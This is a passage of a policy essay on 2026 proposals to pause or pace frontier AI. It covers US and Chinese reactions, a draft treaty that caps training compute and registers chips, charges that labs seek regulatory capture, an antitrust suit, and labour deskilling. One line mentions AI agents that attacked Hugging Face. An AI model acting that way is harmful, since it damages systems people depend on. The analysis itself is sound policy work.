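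In game-theory terms, pausing first makes sense if both governments think the risk is high, because mistrust is then the main obstacle. If China's leaders think the risk is low, they could use the pause to catch up. The pause could be reversed, which limits the damage, but talks with China would have to move quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

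### Washington and Beijing in September 2026

Amodei published the first essay on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and both governments reacted within two days.

President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted there could be some guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising fears about "things that won't happen". The next day he spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026).

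Trump's position is consistent if the risk is close to zero, since a player in the game then has no reason to pause alone. Trump also thinks winning would help deal with the risks. That could be true of misuse by a hostile government, but an American lead would not stop an American company from losing control of its own system.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and called for all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry went further, describing the essay as proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony".

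The best-known Chinese response came from an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, not from either ministry. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said the essay appeared to be about global security but was full of measures to contain China.

Besides the ban on chip sales, Amodei asked for action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute.

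Amodei could answer that the controls give China a reason to negotiate, and that they protect democracies if China refuses. But they also give China a reason to suspect that any slowdown is meant to keep it behind. Liu Shengyu's blog post suggests this suspicion extends beyond officials. He writes that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and that he especially does not want Anthropic to control it.

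Since Beijing was answering a plan that would have kept it behind, its answer is weak evidence of how it would respond to an equal pause. China's leaders show signs of taking some of the risks seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Singer thinks China's position may well change once its own companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their models.

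Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, planned to meet on 24 September. The visit to Washington produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in the second essay. The hotline could give each government evidence of danger from the other's laboratories, though it doesn't limit anything. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the two governments' talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Doing this before making an agreement seems sensible, since neither side can promise much until it knows what it could check.

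### How an agreement could be checked

Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex process of arms control.

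People have been drafting treaties for such a process since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have written a much more detailed draft. Lifland names it as one of two possible deals.

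The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto. A technical body would run it from day to day. Governments would limit AI training by the number of operations it uses:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to hand over their code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
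- Above 10^24, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, and lower than what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model released in late 2024. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers could keep running existing models, but could give them only limited further training.

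Inspectors can enforce these limits because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Within 120 days, each country would find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move them to registered data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

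Scher and colleagues would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track, since Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty with China, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

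The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, so finding them is not enough to verify a pause. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the data centres to tell the difference. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, which would allow fewer inspections.

The limit of 16 chips makes secret training very slow. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone cheating would therefore have to connect many small groups of chips or hide a large group.

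Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a dangerous project, a phrase that could cover sabotage or force. The threat might work against a small country, but if either the United States or China broke the agreement, the main penalty would probably be that the other stopped complying too. Both would therefore keep gathering their own intelligence rather than rely only on the technical body.

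Rivals have accepted intrusive checks under earlier treaties. START involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. However, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure would be intolerable with superintelligence.

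A strict limit on training is also easier to verify than pacing, because inspectors can count chips and operations. To enforce Amodei's proposed waiting period, they would have to know what a company was doing with a new model inside its own offices, and China would have to let foreigners find out. Singer notes that verification science is at an early stage and nobody is yet sure what is technically possible.

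### Where the checks would fail

The biggest weakness is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 operations to train when the agreement begins, and shows how long 16 unmonitored H100s would take to train an equally capable one.

| Years after the agreement begins | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
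|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could legally train such a model without telling anyone. It would probably not be dangerous, since the limit is set below the level that worries Scher and colleagues. But the compute needed for a dangerous model would shrink in the same way. If superintelligence would take 10^27 operations with 2025 methods, it would take 10^24 after a little over six years.

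The technical body could lower the limits each year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might not hear of the next such discovery until someone has used it.

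The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Governments would ban work on more capable general AI, and approved training runs could use only methods on an official list. Scher and colleagues think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. They dislike restricting research, but see no other way to make the limits last.

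Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre because it doesn't show up in satellite photographs, and researchers can test some ideas on a few legal chips. Governments have kept nuclear research secret for decades, but AI methods are already in thousands of published papers, and companies around the world use them for harmless purposes. The ban would probably slow progress considerably without stopping it. If it cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, four years of progress would take about eleven.

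A country could also leave the agreement. The draft lets existing chips keep running existing models, so a government that withdrew would have data centres ready for training. If countries had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a new attempt might take a decade or more, but people would lose most of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues accepted the risk of a quick exit to avoid that loss.

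They believed in November 2025 that their plan would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that delay could undermine it. Much of the plan assumes that dangerous models do not exist yet, so controlling training is enough. Once a model can do a large part of AI research, its owners could use it to find more efficient algorithms without training anything above the limit. Governments would then have to monitor what companies do with existing models, which is more invasive than controlling training.

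Figures from OpenAI and METR suggest that this was no longer a distant possibility by late 2026. Research agents also make tracking a few tens of thousands of human experts less useful. An agreement that began now would need inspectors who could see how companies use their best models as well as how they train new ones.

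## The charge that a slowdown serves the companies' commercial interests

Some measures that would make a slowdown work would also make money for the companies asking for it. If the leading developers agree not to outpace each other, each can spend less on its next model. If the United States keeps advanced chips out of China, American companies face weaker competition. Critics therefore suspect that the companies' warnings are a business strategy, though they don't all have the same strategy in mind.

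### Six versions of the charge

| Version | How the companies would gain | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm as advertising | A product that sounds dangerously capable also sounds worth buying | Warnings that coincide with launches or share sales and make impressive claims | Warnings that lose the company customers |
| Costly safety rules | Small competitors cannot afford to comply | Companies ask for rules that bind everyone and oppose exemptions | Companies accept rules that bind only the largest developers |
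| An agreement not to compete | Each leader spends less on new models without losing customers to the others | Private limits on progress, with no outside inspection | Limits that outsiders set and enforce |
| Export limits | Chinese competitors get fewer chips | Companies want the limits to stay even if China slows down | Companies would relax them in return for a slowdown they could verify |
| Mild rules that head off harsh ones | Legislators who have passed a weak law feel less pressure to pass a strong one | Calls for regulation follow threats of tougher laws | Companies support limits stricter than legislators would otherwise pass |
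| A respectable excuse | Investors blame caution, not failure, for slower progress or lower spending | Progress was already slowing | Progress was speeding up |

Several of these could be true at once, but the first and last conflict. Advertising works best if customers believe models are improving very fast, while a company needs an excuse only if they aren't.

### The suspicions of 2023

In 2023 suspicion fell mainly on Musk, who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter while setting up a competitor to OpenAI. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada thirteen days before the date on the letter, and he announced it publicly that July. The letter's terms suited a latecomer because they would have paused only training beyond GPT-4, leaving everyone else free to catch up while OpenAI waited.

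Other facts fit the charge less well. Musk had given the institute $10 million for safety research in January 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI. Six months would also have been little time to build a competitor from nothing. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that until September 2026 Musk had pointedly stayed out of industry-wide calls for a slowdown. If he had mainly wanted to hold back the leaders, he would have had a reason to join those calls too.

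Musk's motives would explain only his own signature. Many of the best-known signatories, such as Bengio and Russell, were academics with no leading AI company to protect. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, but Emad Mostaque did. He ran Stability AI, a smaller developer that might have gained if the leaders had stopped. The commercial charge has therefore shifted from applying mostly to challengers in 2023 to applying mostly to the leaders in 2026.

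Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that the letter cites first. None of the paper's concerns were about AI becoming too powerful. According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender agreed that AI labs were in an out-of-control race but objected that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'". She was worried about concentrated power, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the environment and to the information people rely on.

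Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute over the same 2021 paper, had since founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Two days after the letter became widely known, DAIR published a reply by Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from what companies already do, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for AI-generated material, but wanted regulators to concentrate on making companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products.

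This criticism does not depend on anyone's motives. A professor who owns no shares can still help to sell chatbots by describing them as digital minds, so pointing out that the signatories were academics does not answer it. The philosopher Émile Torres told Popular Science that enthusiasts promoted AGI as a kind of saviour, billionaires believed them, companies started building it, and the enthusiasts then became frightened by how fast the work was moving.

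In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments testing whether such warnings distract people from present harms. Among more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, not how legislators spend their time, and the two concerns may compete more for legislators' attention.

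The claim that the danger was imaginary looks weaker than it did in 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need minds to cause trouble. But Bender and Gebru were right that companies can profit from being thought dangerous. This problem became much larger once the companies were giving the warnings themselves.

### Anthropic's warning and its share sale

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026) reported the company's valuation as $965 billion. Three days after the filing, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI might become able to develop its own successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

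Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, but it did not ask anyone to stop. Some coverage made this sound stronger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public.

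The Miami Herald told investors that the timing of Anthropic's warning complicated "a clean reading" of it, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also drew attention to the timing. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed for IPOs within the same fortnight.

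Parts of Favaro and Clark's post could appear in a sales brochure. They write that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that one Claude model had made a piece of training code run about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. They also suggest that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, a claim that would make any executive who believed it want to buy the product.

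But they include caveats that an advertiser would probably leave out. They say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. They also report that Claude agents greatly outperformed two human researchers in a safety experiment, but add that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. METR's October assessment later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An accurate claim can still be good advertising, but it is not hype in Bender and Gebru's sense.

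The warning's timing, close to the IPO, is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. 杨 reports in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that Clark had already called for a coordinated way to slow down when he spoke in London in May. Preparing an IPO takes months, so the speech doesn't rule out a commercial motive. But a company that regularly published warnings would probably publish one near its IPO anyway.

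Warnings can also reduce sales. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026), a law firm's digest, records that the US government cited national security in directing Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models. Anthropic restricted access on 12 June, days after releasing Fable widely. There is no evidence that the post caused this order, but the episode shows why warnings about a product's dangers would be risky advertising, since regulators may take them literally and restrict the product.

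Anthropic's safety work may be impossible to separate from its marketing. Amodei writes that the company wanted to prove that a careful developer could also make money, so that its competitors would try to outdo each other on safety. If that strategy works, Anthropic profits from its reputation for caution whether or not it is sincere.

### Safety rules that only large firms can afford

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example because it keeps out new competitors. Safety rules can keep out competitors even when nobody designs them to, because many compliance costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one.

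If rules required a developer to spend $50 million a year on inspectors, audits and security, the cost would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $47 billion by June 2026, according to Cravath. For a company with revenue of $100 million, the same cost would be half its revenue.

This version of the charge became common in May 2023, when Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. But he also said the rules should not burden smaller companies. The California law on frontier AI that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company whose main aim was to burden start-ups would want the heaviest duties to fall on smaller developers instead.

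The charge is harder to dismiss when it concerns open models. Their developers publish them for anyone to download and cannot withdraw or monitor them afterwards. A rule that requires continuous monitoring could prohibit open models altogether, even for well-funded developers. David Sacks, a venture investor and former Trump official, accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda" and, by 杨's account, warned that this agenda could suppress cheaper open models.

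Anyone who fears loss of control also has a reason to worry about open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. A safety rule can be distinguished from a protectionist one by whether it allows open models that testing has shown to be weak. A rule that applies only to dangerous capabilities would leave most of the low-cost competition in place.

### Sacks's challenge

Late on 12 September, the day Amodei published the first pacing essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Berkowitz points out that the US midterm elections were then 51 days away.

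A company's refusal to slow down alone does not show whether it is sincere or wants a cartel. Slowing down alone would be stronger evidence of sincerity than calling for a slowdown, because it would cost the company money. But a sincere company might still refuse if it believes that a less careful competitor would take the lead, since that might make the world less safe. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave that reason in June. A company that wanted a cartel would also refuse, because it would lose customers until the others joined in.

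Sacks still has a point. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitment to delay potentially dangerous research on its own no longer applied when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Karpf's view, Anthropic was winning the race by September. A company that is ahead has less use for that exception, and it is fair to ask how much of its lead it is willing to give up.

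Companies can also take some steps without a competitor's agreement, such as admitting inspectors, publishing test results or delaying their internal use of a new model. Altman seems to have accepted this. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. His statement was a better answer to Sacks than Amodei's request for government help, but six days later it became part of the background to a lawsuit.

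### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down improving their products. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and are asking the court to end the alleged agreement and award damages of three times what subscribers lost.

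The plaintiffs say that most of the deal took place in public, whereas price-fixing cases usually depend on secret meetings. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), their account begins with Amodei's essay, which called for coordination that would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed the same day and committed OpenAI to the first step, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward.

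The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination started earlier. They cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of the leading companies, and say that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. They add that on 15 September OpenAI's head of global policy confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

An agreement could be profitable. For example, suppose two companies each sell $50 billion of AI services a year and spend $30 billion developing new models. If only one halves this spending, it loses $20 billion of sales to the other.

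| | Sales | Spending on new models | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Both halve their spending | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| A company that slows down alone | $30 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| A company that races alone | $70 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |

Neither company wants to slow down alone, but both make $15 billion more if they do it together. The US government has alleged this kind of agreement before. In 1969 it sued the country's main carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing.

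The subscribers say they lose because they pay the same monthly price for a worse product than competition would have given them. If a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $2 less each month, each subscriber would lose $24 a year and could claim three times that, or $72. Claims from ten million subscribers would total $720 million.

The plaintiffs will have difficulty showing that there was an agreement at all. American courts do not treat similar behavior by competitors as illegal in itself, and praising an essay is not the same as accepting a limit. Amodei had not proposed a numerical one. Harm will also be difficult to show, because the plaintiffs concede that no effect on products has appeared yet, though they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives. METR's finding in October that Anthropic's progress had sped up does not help their case.

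Companies that are proved to have made an agreement may not be able to defend it by saying that it makes AI safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. This is why Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations matters. The request may suggest that he knew the plan might be illegal, but he also announced the plan and asked the government for permission, which organisers of an ordinary cartel do not usually do.

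The plaintiffs do not oppose slowing down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not mind if each company decides to slow down by itself, and Fortune adds that they do not object if the companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs' position is close to that of Karpf, who also objects mainly to who would be in charge.

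No court has ruled on any of these claims. Levine reported on 3 October that the companies had not yet responded and had until 14 or 15 October to do so. The judge had not certified a class, so the case could not yet go ahead on behalf of other subscribers. The first case conference was due on 23 December 2026.

### Chinese rivals, harsher laws and a possible plateau

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* lists several other ways the leading companies might benefit. One is that export limits would stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba from catching up.

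That benefit is real, since Chinese companies offer cheap alternatives to American models. But the safety argument leads to the same demand, because a longer American lead gives democracies more time to slow down. The motive therefore can't be inferred from the demand alone. The companies' response to a Chinese offer of a slowdown that inspectors can verify would be better evidence. EconoTimes describes Amodei's limits as applying to countries and companies that do not agree to make safety a priority. If Anthropic wanted to keep the limits after such an agreement, the commercial explanation would be much more plausible.

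A slowdown on the companies' terms could also put off stricter laws. Sanders and Casar announced their ban nine days before Amodei's essay, and members of Congress were pleading with the Speaker to keep it in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

This is probably the most plausible version, partly because it doesn't require anyone to lie. An executive can believe both that AI is dangerous and that Sanders's bill is a bad way to deal with it. Amodei's second essay, which calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, is consistent with that. But the timing does not fit perfectly. Clark's speech and Anthropic's June post came months before the proposed ban, although in March Sanders had introduced his bill to halt new data centres.

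The details of legislation would be better evidence than dates. Altman said publicly that OpenAI welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements". That could mean holding every developer to the same high standard, or it could mean overriding stronger state laws with a weak federal one, which a company trying to avoid regulation would want.

The last version of the charge is that a safety slowdown would give companies a convenient explanation for a plateau in AI progress. EconoTimes points to the difficulty of finding new training data and building data centres, and to the huge sums that companies have to recover. On this account, a slowdown would let them concentrate on profits.

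Neither METR's figures for Anthropic nor Google DeepMind's own index shows a plateau. The point about spending still holds, because even fast progress may cost more than it earns. According to 杨, on the day Anthropic published its June warning, its president, Daniela Amodei, described model training as extremely capital-intensive and said that public markets were well suited to financing it. But investors who are about to buy shares want to hear about growth, so this would be a bad time to invent an excuse for slower growth.

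### What a real slowdown would cost

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to $47 billion by June 2026. If it grew at a constant percentage rate over about five months, a company two months behind on the same path would have had about $24 billion when Anthropic had $47 billion. Better models were surely not the only cause of the growth, but even a short delay could be expensive.

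The company's valuation depends on this growth continuing. Investors were valuing Anthropic at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic was also reportedly telling them it could eventually compete for a $30 trillion market, a figure Karpf mentions with some scorn. If a slowdown made those hopes less believable, shareholders would lose far more than the company saved on training.

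This is good evidence against the simplest versions of the charge, but the figures only show what a company would lose by falling behind its rivals. Amodei wants all the leading companies to slow down together, which would leave customers with no better product to switch to. In the two-company example, an agreement remains profitable as long as slower progress costs each company less than $15 billion, or 30% of its sales. The loss would very probably stay below that limit in a mature industry, but it could easily exceed it in one where a company's sales can grow fivefold in half a year.

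The cost also depends on what the companies mean by slowing down. The waiting periods that forecasters expect to delay advanced AI by weeks would cost the companies little, so agreeing to them is weak evidence of sincerity. OpenAI's decision to postpone its IPO, which Altman linked to safety work, may have cost more.

Campaigners outside the industry are asking for things that no leading company wants. PauseAI wants a global treaty to stop the training of stronger models, and the Sanders-Casar bill would threaten violators with prison and their companies with closure. It makes little sense to see these campaigns as a front for the industry. They may still help it unintentionally, because a proposal to admit inspectors looks moderate beside one to imprison executives.

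### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincere campaigners and self-interested companies can support the same rule without plotting together. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Laws in parts of the American South banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while giving only the Baptists' reasons in public.

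The Baptists in this story are sincere, and the bootleggers' profits do not make the Baptists wrong about drink. Yandle was explaining why some regulations succeed politically. A moral argument makes a law respectable, while people with money at stake pay for the lobbying and monitor the law's details.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023. He cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI chief executives as bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open models. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had his own commercial interest in light regulation.

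The comparison with Yandle's example fits best for particular measures. Export limits have sincere supporters who want more time for safety, and they also give American developers an advantage over Chinese ones. An antitrust waiver could allow companies to have useful conversations about dangerous models, but it could also make it easier for them to agree on spending. The comparison fits poorly for a halt to training, because the leading companies do not support one. Both groups in Yandle's example wanted the same law, whereas PauseAI and Anthropic want very different ones.

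The roles are also less distinct than in Yandle's story, since the same person can play both. Amodei may fully believe his warnings and still hold shares that would rise in value if the government adopted his proposals. Even he might not know how much those shares affect his judgement about which proposals are sensible.

Legislators can write a better rule without first determining the companies' motives. They can exempt models that tests show to be weak, so that safety requirements do not shut out small developers. They can let an official attend any meeting covered by an antitrust waiver and forbid discussion of prices and budgets. They can also give decisions about the pace of development to people who own no shares in the companies. Companies that mainly want protection from competition would have more reason to oppose these conditions than sincere companies, which would lose little from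 them.

Yandle's theory also gives campaigners a reason to worry about what a successful campaign would produce. When the Baptists and the bootleggers disagree about the details of a law, the bootleggers usually have more money and follow the process more closely, so the law tends to match their version. For AI, that would mean chip controls and inspections that the leading companies can accept, and no halt to training.

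## The charge that AI is built to cheapen and deskill labour

Employers also have a stake in how fast AI develops, because it could let them pay less for skilled work. Some socialist and labour writers argue that AI is built for this purpose. They disagree about what this implies for a pause, but most of them start from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974).

### Braverman's account of deskilling

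Harry Braverman worked as a coppersmith and in the steel industry before he became a publisher. Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, argued that managers under capitalism tend to break skilled jobs into simple ones, so that they can control the work and pay less for it. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who developed "scientific management". Braverman found three principles in Taylor's writings:

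1. Managers gather the knowledge that workers carry in their heads and turn it into rules.
2. They move the planning to a separate department, so that workers no longer decide how to do the job.
3. They use their monopoly of that knowledge to specify each task, including how to do it and how long it should take.

Taylor applied this to his own trade. A machinist at a lathe used experience to judge how fast to run it, how deep to cut and when to sharpen the tool. Taylor counted twelve such variables, ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over 26 years, and reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best settings. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the tests instead of their own judgement.

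Splitting up a job saves money even if nobody works any faster. Suppose a job takes eight hours, but only two of them need a skilled worker, who costs $60 an hour. Someone who can do only the easy parts costs $20 an hour. The job costs $480 if the skilled worker does all of it and $240 if the employer divides it between them. The mathematician Charles Babbage explained this in 1832, and Braverman called it the general law of the capitalist division of labour.

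Taylor was open about his aim, writing that his system would not reach its full potential until almost all the machines were run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments, and who are therefore cheaper". He offered higher pay to workers who met his targets, but later complained that employers cut these bonuses once workers had sped up.

In an introduction to the 1998 edition, John Bellamy Foster reports the main objections to Braverman, including that he paid too little attention to new skills and to workers' resistance. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman himself thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily makes all work more menial. Taylor's planning departments, for example, created new office jobs while taking decisions away from machinists. So finding that AI makes some jobs more skilled would not refute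 Braverman.

### How critics apply the theory to AI

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI*, from July 2026, makes the charge most bluntly, calling AI a "weapon of class war from above". Workers can bargain for better pay when employers need what they know, and the essay argues that investors are spending billions on AI to get that knowledge more cheaply. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella had defended Bernie Sanders's proposal to put half the stock of the big AI companies into a public fund. The July essay replies that a change of owner would not change what the technology does to workers.

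Jason Resnikoff, a historian of automation and former union organiser, expects employers to use AI mainly to split jobs up. In New Labor Forum's *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, Resnikoff imagines film studios replacing a screenwriter with two cheaper workers, one who prompts a chatbot and one who polishes the script. Employers did something similar in offices when they brought in computers to cut clerical payrolls, replacing skilled clerks with large numbers of poorly paid women who punched data onto cards. The number of clerical workers went up, but the new jobs were more monotonous.

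The journalist Brian Merchant has collected accounts from hundreds of workers. In the podcast interview *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes translators who now spend their time correcting AI drafts. Their managers can then argue that checking takes less skill than translating, and pay less for it. Managers can also use the mere possibility of automation to discourage workers from asking for a raise or forming a union. Merchant gathers many of these accounts through a newsletter series called "AI Killed My Job" and acknowledges that respondents are partly self-selecting. The accounts show that employers use these tactics, but not how often.

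Developers train models on text and code that skilled people wrote, much as Taylor collected what machinists knew. But Taylor took the planning away from workers and left them the physical work, whereas a programmer with a coding agent may decide what to build while the agent writes the code. Whether that counts as deskilling depends on how much judgement the programmer still needs and who makes the decisions.

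### Lost skill, cheaper labour and replacement

Critics often use "deskilling" for three different harms, and a pause would affect them differently.

| Harm | What happens | Example | What a pause on stronger models would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | People can no longer do unaided what they once could, or never learn to do it | A doctor who misses growths when the software is off | Little, since existing tools can cause it |
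| Cheaper labour | The job survives, but the employer can pay less or hire someone less skilled | A translator who now corrects AI drafts | Little at first |
| Replacement | The employer needs fewer people, or none | An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator | More, since stronger models can do more jobs |

A worker can lose bargaining power without losing their job or skills. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude. He has kept his job and presumably his skills, but he feels replaceable, which weakens his position if he asks for more money.

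The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

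That is a worrying fall, but the study had no control group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that seasonal variation or a change in the patients could explain it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection fell most in the centres that started with the highest rates. This could mean that even very good doctors come to rely on the software. The same pattern would also be expected if those centres had had an unusually good three months beforehand.

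A Norwegian trial was better designed to answer this question. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
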